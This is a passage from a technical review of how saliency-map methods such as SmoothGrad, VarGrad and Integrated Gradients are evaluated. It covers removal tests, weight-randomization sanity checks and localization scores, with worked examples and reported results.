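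The inequality limits how much information a map contains, not how well the map ranks pixels. Taking absolute values also discards information, because it removes the signs. But it moves pixels with large negative derivatives up the ranking, which is sensible if the aim is to find every pixel that matters. A better score after processing therefore doesn't prove that a test is broken. Song and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that a higher ROAR ranking isn't by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model.

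### Blurring real maps

They tested the effect of blur on nine types of saliency map, including SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and squared versions of the vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The images came from CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They removed 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels and averaged five trials for each of the 81 combinations of map, dataset and removal rate. They then repeated the test after applying either a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel or a max filter three pixels wide to the finished maps.

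| Filter | ROAR: accuracy fell in | ROAD: accuracy fell in |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Max filter | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

If filtering made no difference, accuracy would fall in about half the cases. The 81 cases aren't independent, since they share datasets and base methods, but the result is still far too lopsided to be due to chance. The counts show only the direction of the effect, not its size, which varied and was largest on the bird photographs. Only Grad-CAM showed no consistent change, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a one-pixel blur hardly alters them.

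ROAD's neighbour filling doesn't remove the advantage of blur, and may even contribute to it, since it restores scattered pixels better than large patches.

An earlier experiment suggests the same thing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced InputIBA, a method that adds as much noise as possible to the input without changing the network's answer, then highlights the pixels it must leave intact. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, InputIBA scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps, and the difference disappeared.

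But the same experiment shows that a detailed map can do well. Even without smoothing, InputIBA did far better than Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. With those two methods, accuracy stayed near its original level until 70% of the pixels were removed. Smoothing closed a small gap between good methods, much smaller than the gap that already separated them from the bad ones.

### Measuring blur

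Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values, measures how blurry a map or mask is. In a mask, where each pixel is either removed or kept, it counts the neighbouring pairs with one pixel removed and the other kept, so it measures the length of the border between the two regions. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random mask that removes 90% of the pixels has about 18,000 such pairs, while a mask that removes a rectangle of the same area has at most about 850.

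Song and colleagues compared the total variation of each method's unfiltered masks with its ROAR accuracy. Lower total variation went with lower accuracy, which is a better ROAR score. In a linear fit, total variation accounted for 83 to 96% of the variance in accuracy between maps, depending on the dataset and removal rate. They recommend reporting a measure of possible bias, such as total variation, alongside ROAR scores.

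The fit suggests that compact masks explain much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which is consistent with Hooker and colleagues' observation that these two methods tend to remove whole objects. But Song and colleagues don't discuss the two methods separately, and the line may predict either one poorly despite the good overall fit. With nine maps and an R-squared of 0.83, a single map can still fall more than one standard deviation from the line.

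Sampling error is a plausible reason why both methods produce compact masks even though neither mixes neighbouring pixels. Suppose the derivatives at a pixel are normally distributed around zero. With 15 noisy copies, the mean of their squares typically misses its true value by 37%, so pixels with similar true values get similar scores. Averaging the derivatives first and squaring afterwards gives a typical error of 141% of the expected value. Neighbouring pixels that should have the same score then get very different ones, which leaves speckle in the mask. Squaring before averaging can therefore give a smoother map from the same gradients.

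But blur can't explain all of the ROAR results. On Birdsnap, accuracy after removing 90% of pixels by plain SmoothGrad's ranking was 27 points higher than after removing them at random. If total variation determined accuracy, SmoothGrad's masks would have to be much more speckled than random ones. They can't be, because at 90% removal even the most speckled mask possible has about 20,000 border pairs in a 224 by 224 image, only 11% more than a random mask. SmoothGrad's poor score must come mostly from something else, such as leakage or the treatment of signs.

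### When a blurry map is right

The filtering experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, because Song and colleagues changed only the blur. They found that blurring a map usually improves its score. It is harder to tell whether the higher score reflects a bias in the test or a real improvement in the map.

Objects cover connected regions, and networks detect them with filters that combine neighbouring pixels. If a network recognises a heron by its neck, a map that marks the whole neck may describe this better than one that marks scattered points along it. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) offer a more specific argument for blurring, based on maps that multiply the gradient by the image. In a ReLU network, the values in such a map add up to the class score, apart from some constant terms. Summing them over a small region therefore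 gives that region's net contribution.

Suppose a network detects an edge by computing $5x_1 - 5x_2$ for two neighbouring pixels with values 0.9 and 0.8. The pixels contribute 4.5 and −4.0. A single-pixel map shows these contributions correctly, but it is easy to misread because each pixel looks very important while the pair adds only 0.5 to the score. Blurring combines the two values and shows roughly how much the pair matters.

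Whether this argument holds depends on the network. When Rao and colleagues blurred maps that multiply the gradient by the image, the maps located objects better on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. They suspected that batch normalization was the cause, because it recentres the values inside a network and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. Adding batch normalization to VGG11 removed the benefit, which supports their explanation. Blurring Integrated Gradients maps helped locate objects on both networks.

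They also compared blur with SmoothGrad, using two base methods on two networks. Blurring the finished map gave better localization scores than noise averaging in three of the four cases, although it also spread some importance into regions that couldn't have affected the output. Noise averaging may therefore use a lot of computation to get a benefit that a simple filter provides, at least for locating objects.

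### Separating noise averaging from blur

Noise averaging and blurring are different operations, even if the resulting pictures look alike. A blur mixes each value in the map with its neighbours' values, which SmoothGrad never does. In a linear model, for example, SmoothGrad returns the weights unchanged, while a blur would alter them.

SmoothGrad also computes a new gradient for every noisy copy, and these extra gradients can contain information about the network that a single gradient doesn't. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't apply when comparing SmoothGrad with the vanilla gradient. The same is true of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The inequality shows only that their ROAR scores could be high for a bad reason.

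To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could blur a single squared gradient until its masks have the same total variation as those of SmoothGrad-Squared, then run ROAR on both. If the scores matched, compact masks would be enough to explain SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage. If SmoothGrad-Squared still did better, the noisy copies would be contributing something that blur can't. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

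Muzellec and colleagues provide the closest substitute. They filtered fine detail out of finished maps and scored them on 1,280 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They didn't retrain the network, and they chose the filter strength to maximise the score instead of matching another map's total variation. Their score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. The last column comes from a separate run that replaced missing pixels with random noise instead of zeros.

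| Map | Zeros, unfiltered | Zeros, filtered | Noise, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

With zeros as the replacement, filtering the vanilla gradient closes more than half of its gap to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, without any noisy copies. The remaining gap of 0.08 may come from the noisy copies, though the squaring could also contribute. Plain SmoothGrad beats the vanilla gradient by 0.05 before filtering and 0.04 after, so its smaller gain seems mostly unrelated to blur. The filter doesn't improve SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which is what we would expect if their maps were already smooth.

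But in the last column, where random noise replaces the missing pixels, all four maps score within 0.02 of each other. The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad therefore depends on what replaces the missing pixels, so it is hard to conclude that using noisy copies helps find more important pixels.

The ranking also depends on the network. When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored −0.02 and −0.09 on a ConvNeXt, below the vanilla gradient's −0.01. On a vision transformer they scored 0.17 and 0.16, above the vanilla gradient's 0.09.

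Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether blur alone raises their score. They made 1,000 meaningless maps, each a smooth blob at a random position, and then scattered the pixels of each blob to make a speckled version. The blobs scored −0.018 and the speckled maps 0.041, so blur did not raise the score.

The difference came almost entirely from deletion, where the fixed network lost more confidence when the missing pixels were scattered. Retraining reverses this, as the random rectangle shows, so ROAR favours compact masks. A new network learns to cope with scattered holes but can't recover a missing bird. Muzellec and colleagues' score gave blobs no advantage, so the improvement they got from filtering is evidence that blurring can help a vanilla gradient map identify important regions, at least on that network.

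### A test without a mask

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) avoids masks by treating a saliency map as a direction in which to move the image. The test has four steps.

1. Compute a map for each image.
2. Subtract the map from the image, scaled to a chosen strength.
3. Add a little noise to the result and clean it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, so that it looks like an ordinary image again.
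4. Retrain a classifier on the altered images and count the test images it misclassifies at that strength or any weaker one.

GOAR uses the size and sign of each value in the map, while ROAR uses the values only to decide which pixels to remove. For example, suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. The map (1, 2) matches this difference and (2, 1) doesn't, but ROAR gives both maps the same score once it has removed both pixels.

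Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 inputs, all of which reveal the class. They mixed the correct map with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave noisier maps worse scores, while ROAR and ROAD gave all of them the same score. They also used three tabular datasets and simple models whose correct explanations are known, and correlated each test's scores with six measures of agreement with those explanations. All 18 correlations were positive for GOAR and negative for ROAR. Tables have no neighbouring pixels, so blur can't be why ROAR failed there.

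On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, every method tested did worse than random in both ROAR and ROAD. In GOAR, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best. This supports the earlier evidence that ROAR underrates plain SmoothGrad, but it doesn't show that averaging improves on a single gradient.

GOAR probably has biases of its own. It moves images along the map, which favours gradient methods because the gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest. The cleaning step could also treat smooth and speckled maps differently. Without this step, every method again did worse than random, because the new classifier learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps. Park and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove these traces when they are smooth, which would put blurry maps at a disadvantage.

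GOAR also can't settle the question about SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Their values are never negative, so subtracting either map can never raise pixel values, even where raising them would reduce the class score more.

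## Tests with randomized models and labels

The results of every removal test depend on how researchers choose to damage the image. Adebayo and colleagues left the image intact and instead replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change. A map that stays the same is no better for studying the network than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

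### Three ways to erase what a network has learned

1. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again. Do the same to the next layer down while the layers above it stay random, and continue to the bottom. For Inception v3 on ImageNet this cascade took 17 steps.
2. Randomize a single layer, leave all the others trained, and repeat for each layer in turn.
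3. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight tests on Inception v3 and on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They ran the label test only on the small networks.

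They compared maps using four measures. Two are rank correlations of the pixels, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third is structural similarity (SSIM), and the fourth correlates the directions of the edges in each block of the two maps. As a baseline for low scores, they compared vanilla gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

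### Which maps changed

Vanilla gradient maps changed clearly in these tests, while Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. In one example, Guided Backprop maps of a bone X-ray looked almost the same for a trained network and for one with completely random weights.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The correlation with the original map also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

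The only SmoothGrad result that Adebayo and colleagues describe in the text is that its maps, like the vanilla gradient's, changed substantially in the label test. They show its results in the weight tests only in pictures and plots, and they list only the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM as methods that pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, interprets the pictures as a pass, but points out that the SmoothGrad map turns into a noisy edge detector when the weights become random, rather than dissolving into noise.

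There is less evidence on VarGrad. The appendix defines it and plots it for a small network on MNIST, without comment on how it performed. The paper does not define SmoothGrad-Squared.

A tiny network shows where the edges in a saliency map come from. It slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the outputs. The derivative at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a flat part of the image, neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so the derivative is constant there, but it changes at edges whatever the weights are.

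Averaging over noise doesn't remove this effect. It replaces each ReLU's on-or-off state with the probability that the ReLU is on,

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(w*x)_{ij}}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $w*x$ is the filter's output on the clean image, $\lVert w\rVert$ is the overall size of the filter's weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is also constant in flat areas and different at edges. In this network, then, SmoothGrad is a softened edge detector even when the weights are random.

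### Averaging a map that fails

Noise averaging can't fix a base method whose maps don't depend on the network's weights. If the base method gives the same map for a trained and a random network on every noisy copy of the input, then the mean, mean square, and variance of those maps are also the same for both networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested this on three networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs. They randomized the weights from the top down, looked at the maps of 15 detections, and scored six visible properties, such as whether the randomized network's map acted as an edge detector or had a new texture. The maximum score, 7, means the map is very sensitive to the weights.

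| Network | Guided Backprop | Guided Backprop with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging changed none of the scores. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backprop produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after the weights were randomized, with or without averaging. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop discards nothing and is identical to the vanilla gradient, which explains its high score on that model. The scores were judged by eye on a coarse scale, so small effects of averaging could have gone unnoticed.

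Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, examined why Integrated Gradients keeps the outline of the object after the weights are randomized. The method's last step multiplies by the difference between the image and the reference image, which doesn't depend on the weights. They ran the randomization cascade on an Inception network with and without this step, using ten images. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade on.

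They then trained networks on MNIST with shuffled labels and made four versions of Integrated Gradients, with and without the multiplication and with and without SmoothGrad. The digit remained visible in both versions with the multiplication, and both versions without it looked random. Averaging made no obvious difference, which makes sense because it largely cancels the noise in the copies but not the image they share.

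The same test gave a different result for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After randomization, its maps lost nearly all similarity to the originals, even with the multiplication. They suggest that the numbers representing a word have no visible structure to carry over, and that positive and negative values cancel when added into one score per word.

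### Why speckle makes the test easy to pass

A saliency map must depend on the network's weights to be faithful, but that dependence is not enough. Suppose someone seeds a random number generator with the weights and displays the output as a map. Changing any weight changes the whole map, so it passes every test that randomizes the weights, yet it contains no information about which pixels matter.

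Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM. One factor in SSIM compares the patterns in matching patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to its minimum, which counts as the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the vanilla gradient has an advantage. Binder and colleagues expect SmoothGrad to have a smaller advantage.

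Averaging could worsen a map's result in this test. Suppose the maps of a trained and a random network both contain the same outline of the object, with variance 1, and each has its own independent speckle, with variance 9. The correlation between the maps is $1/(1+9)$, or 0.10, which looks like a clear pass. If we average each map over 25 noisy copies, and the speckle is independent from copy to copy, the speckle's variance falls to 0.36 and the correlation rises to $1/1.36$, or 0.74.

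The outline is the same in both cases, so the averaged map scores worse only because it has less speckle. The worse score is still useful, because in this example 74% of the variation in the averaged map would be there even if the network had learned nothing, and a person looking at the map would see mostly that part.

The choice of similarity measure can have as large an effect. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all the weights of an image classifier that produces its own smooth, non-negative maps. The original and randomized maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a complete failure of the test, but their highest-ranked tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

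SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have the same problem because their values are also never negative. For two unrelated non-negative maps, cosine similarity is about $1/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the standard deviation of the map's values divided by their mean. If every pixel has the same true score and the derivatives are normally distributed around zero, the maps show only sampling error. Two single squared gradients then have a cosine similarity of 0.33, and two SmoothGrad-Squared maps, each averaged over 15 noisy copies, have a similarity of 0.88. Rank correlation would be near zero for both pairs.

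### Trained layers under random ones

The cascade randomizes layers from the top down, so for most of the test the lower layers are still trained. Binder and colleagues argue that a good map should therefore keep some of its structure. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, and the pixel should get a low value before and after randomization.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose random weights combine two equally large groups of active units in a layer, and one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is only about 3% by their formula. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomizing that layer may barely alter the class scores, in which case a map that changed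 a great deal would be wrong.

This could explain a result that puzzled Binder and colleagues. Guided Backprop does badly in the cascade, but it clearly beat the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test where Binder and colleagues covered the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches and measured the drop in the class score. They conclude that the cascade can show whether randomization affects a map, but not which of two maps is better. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) accordingly uses the cascade only as a complementary diagnostic.

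The layers can also be randomized from the bottom up instead of from the top down. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in both orders, but SSIM fell faster from the bottom up, and the gaps between methods shrank. Even Guided Backprop's maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, changed noticeably.

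Averaged maps show the effect of trained lower layers in *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026). Saini and Manikandan ran the cascading randomization test on a MobileNetV2 that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves, and measured the rank correlations between SmoothGrad maps before and after randomization.

| Randomized part | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.746 |
| Down to the last block | 0.808 |
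| Whole network | 0.256 |

The SmoothGrad map kept most of its ranking until the lower layers were randomized too. Grad-CAM's correlation fell from 0.392 to 0.177 in the same test. Saini and Manikandan call the SmoothGrad result a partial failure and conclude that its maps depend substantially on the structure of the image rather than on the learned classifier.

Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a milder reading, since a random classifier on top of trained layers still responds to the parts of the leaf that those layers detect. The map may correctly show where the score is sensitive, but it would still mislead a farmer who took the highlighted spots as the reason for a diagnosis, because the network with the random classifier can't make a diagnosis. The study didn't include the vanilla gradient, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from averaging.

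Averaging doesn't always leave a strong outline in the map after the weights are randomized. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, leaving out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. On the transformer, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad were among the methods whose similarity came closest to zero. The paper warns that sensitivity to the weights doesn't imply faithfulness. It also finds that the routes by which importance travels back through a network can differ clearly between a trained and a randomized network, even when their maps look alike.

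### When both networks should give the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network's saliency map should highlight that digit, and so will the map of a random network that reacts to any bright stroke. The two maps are then similar because both are correct, so their similarity doesn't show a flaw in the saliency method. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle.

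The researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular part of the image. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to distinguish these from whole digits. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit, and a second learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added. A third task put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

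In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object with both the vanilla gradient and Guided Backprop, while the random networks' maps didn't single it out. Guided Backprop therefore passed a test it had failed on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original results may partly reflect the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

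They judged the maps by eye and didn't try noise averaging. Their results show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it is reliable on ordinary photographs. Someone who uses it on a photograph of a centred bird still can't tell from the map whether the network was trained. The same objection applies to the leaf study, where each photograph shows one leaf on a plain background, so part of SmoothGrad's high correlation may come from both networks responding to the leaf.

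### Putting the averaging inside the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to remove the advantage that speckled maps have by averaging every method's maps before comparing them. Their revised test makes 50 noisy copies of each image, averages the maps separately for the trained and randomized networks, and computes the SSIM between the two averages. Using more than 50 copies changed the scores little.

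For the vanilla gradient, this is the same as running the older test on SmoothGrad with 50 copies. The revised test therefore directly measures how averaging changes the result, and it agrees with the worked example. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based maps on both networks but hardly changed for Guided Backprop. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on the ResNet-18. Speckle had improved the gradient methods' scores on the older test, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

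For SmoothGrad, the test is harder to interpret because it averages maps that are already averages. Hedström and colleagues used 20 copies for SmoothGrad, so the test combines 1,000 gradients. Two rounds of Gaussian noise are also equivalent to one stronger round. If the levels are 0.1 and 0.2 of the pixel range, the result is SmoothGrad at a level of about 0.22, apart from the handling of signs. The actual noise may have been weaker, because the paper's formula divides these numbers by the pixel range, whereas Smilkov and colleagues multiply by it. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test blurs the distinction between SmoothGrad and its base method. They add that speckle is arguably a real property of a map, and that removing it before the test could misrepresent how the map performs in use.

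Their second revision doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the counts, which is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they spread out evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat{e})$ that of the map for the random network. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map should become more disordered.

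Guided Backprop ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses part of the original ranking. No method was best across all four combinations of network and dataset. SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and another method sometimes ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

However, entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves it unchanged. A map that moved from the bird to the sky after randomization would score zero if its values stayed the same. The measure therefore gives no credit to speckle for being uncorrelated, but it also doesn't reflect where the important pixels are, which is what people want from a saliency map.

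Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, meaning whether scores stay stable under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 in 16 comparisons. The entropy version was best in nine and the averaging version in seven, often by small margins. None of these comparisons included SmoothGrad, so the revisions' better reliability may not carry over to averaged maps.

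## Localization scores and planted ground truth

Localization scores measure where in an image a saliency map assigns importance. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye whether SmoothGrad highlighted the object or the background, and a localization score quantifies that judgement. Noise averaging raises the scores for small objects in artificial scenes, lowers them on ordinary photographs, and either lowers them or makes no difference on chest X-rays.

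The conclusions we can draw about a network from a localization score depend on how the experimenter chose the target region. In many studies, a person outlines the object in a photograph, and the experimenter assumes that the network uses that object. In others, the experimenter plants a known region that the network has to use to be accurate. Researchers call both regions "ground truth", but the outline shows only where the object is, not whether the network needs it.

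### What the scores reward

The pointing game finds the pixel with the highest value in the map and counts a hit if that pixel lies in the target region. The score is the share of images with a hit. In their work on the theory of gradient smoothing, Zhou and colleagues check the top five pixels instead of one.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two measures that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls inside the target region $G$:

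$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p},$$

where $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, with any negative values already removed or made positive. Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the region has $K$ pixels, it is the share of the map's $K$ highest pixels that lie inside the region.

A row of eight invented pixels shows how these measures can disagree. The object covers pixels 5 to 7, and the blur replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, treating values beyond the row as zero.

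| Map | Values of pixels 1 to 8 | Pointing game | Mass | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 12, 0, 0, 9, 6, 9, 0 | miss | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Blurred | 4, 4, 4, 3, 5, 8, 5, 3 | hit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Blurring splits the speck at pixel 2 into three weak values, so the map passes the pointing game and gets a perfect rank score. It also spreads importance past the edge of the object, which lowers the mass score.

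Blurring a finished saliency map can change its localization score enough to matter in practice. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports that blurring hardly changed Grad-CAM's pointing-game results but was increasingly important for methods that use the gradient directly.

Squaring the blurred map raises its mass score from 0.50 to 0.63, because the largest values are inside the object and squaring makes them larger relative to the rest. The rank score stays at 1.00, since squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. To test SmoothGrad-Squared fairly on mass, we therefore have to compare it with a squared single gradient.

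### CLEVR-XAI: asking about one object among several

Arras and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them, because they wanted the relevant object to change with the question while the picture stayed the same. Each scene has 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the map for the network's answer should highlight that sphere.

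A program generates the scene and the question, so it records which objects the question is about and which pixels they cover. Arras and colleagues made 10,000 scenes with 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparisons, counting or positions. The network takes an image and a question and chooses among 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

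They scored maps only for correct answers. In one example of a wrong answer, the network was asked about a yellow ball and answered "brown", apparently because it relied on a brown cylinder. A faithful map would highlight the cylinder and score zero.

The researchers tested four versions of SmoothGrad (plain, multiplied by the input, squared before averaging, and both squared and multiplied) and one of VarGrad. For each, they tried five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.30 of the pixel range and 20, 50, 100 or 300 noisy copies. They also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one value per pixel, then reported whichever setting scored highest on the simple questions.

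The best setting for both methods was a noise level of 0.05 with 300 copies. Squared SmoothGrad did best on mass and plain SmoothGrad on rank, both without multiplying by the input. The best vanilla gradient was also squared for mass and unsquared for rank, and it combined the channels in the same way, so comparing the two on either score isolates the effect of averaging. The table gives mean scores.

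| Questions and target | Mass: squared gradient | Mass: SmoothGrad-Squared | Mass: VarGrad | Rank: gradient | Rank: SmoothGrad | Rank: VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, object asked about | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Same, large objects only | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Same, colour questions only | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Simple, all objects in the scene | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
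| Complex, uniquely identified objects | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

On the simple questions, averaging raises the mass score by 0.11 and the rank score by 0.15. With about 39,000 questions, sampling error is far too small to explain these gains. The target covers 2.6% of the image on average, so a random ranking would score about 0.03. All of these maps score much higher.

The gain from averaging depends on the size of the object. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the image), averaging slightly lowers the mass score and raises SmoothGrad's rank score by only 0.03. A single gradient already puts 82% of its squared importance on these objects.

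When the target is every object in the scene, the mass score rises with averaging but the rank score falls. SmoothGrad's highest-ranked pixels are more often on the right object than the vanilla gradient's, but further down the ranking it includes more empty background, possibly because noise gives the plain grey background a texture for the network to respond to. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps improved most visually on uniform backgrounds, so here the maps may look better despite the lower rank score.

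The gain also depends on tuning. Arras and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for scoring, and their grid has 800 combinations for SmoothGrad but only 20 for the vanilla gradient. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, close to what Smilkov and colleagues recommend, SmoothGrad and VarGrad lose at least 0.10 in mass and 0.08 in rank. SmoothGrad-Squared then scores at most 0.50 on mass, compared with 0.49 for the single squared gradient. SmoothGrad could keep about half its gain on rank. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier has no list of correct regions to tune against, so the gain at the recommended settings is more realistic.

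The original ROAR experiments lacked a control that averages the gradients first and discards the sign afterwards. The SmoothGrad version that ranked best here does this, because it combines the colour channels by taking the largest absolute value. It did at least as well as squaring before averaging, and better than VarGrad on most of the targets. So for finding the object in these scenes, the fluctuation of the gradient doesn't seem to add anything beyond the size of its mean.

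Averaging also scored well below some other methods on the same network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on mass and 0.53 on rank. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it, scored 0.85 and 0.72. Smooth-looking maps can still score poorly, as Grad-CAM's did, with 0.09 and 0.17.

The target regions may leave out relevant evidence. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to tell it apart from the other objects, so some sensitivity to them may be legitimate. The regions also exclude shadows, which could reveal an object's shape. Arras and colleagues tested their assumption about the regions on questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, and most methods' scores barely changed. But SmoothGrad-Squared's gain on mass shrank from 0.11 to 0.06 on these questions,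 which have the least ambiguous targets.

### Outlined objects in photographs and X-rays

Averaging does worse against human outlines. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, tested whether maps from image classifiers can find objects in OpenImages, a large collection of photographs with pixel-by-pixel outlines. They scored the maps by average precision, which measures what share of the selected pixels are on the object as the threshold for selecting them is lowered. A perfect score is 100.

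| Network | Vanilla gradient | With SmoothGrad | Guided Backprop | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 55.6 | 49.1 | 55.2 | 43.2 |
| Inception | 55.1 | 48.3 | 54.6 | 47.8 |
| ResNet | 53.7 | 39.6 | 52.7 | 43.7 |

Noise averaging lowers the score in all six cases, by 6.5 to 14.1 points. The averages in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, with a smaller drop for the vanilla gradient (54.0 to 49.6), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

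Choe and colleagues applied a wide Gaussian blur to every map before scoring it, which removed most of the speckle even from the vanilla gradient. The comparison therefore mainly shows how noise averaging affects the broad pattern of the map, and it made that pattern worse. The study used 50 noisy copies, and its preliminary tests showed little benefit from adding more, so the poor result probably wasn't due to too few copies. Integrated Gradients, which averages over dimmed images instead of noisy ones, scored higher than the vanilla gradient on all three networks.

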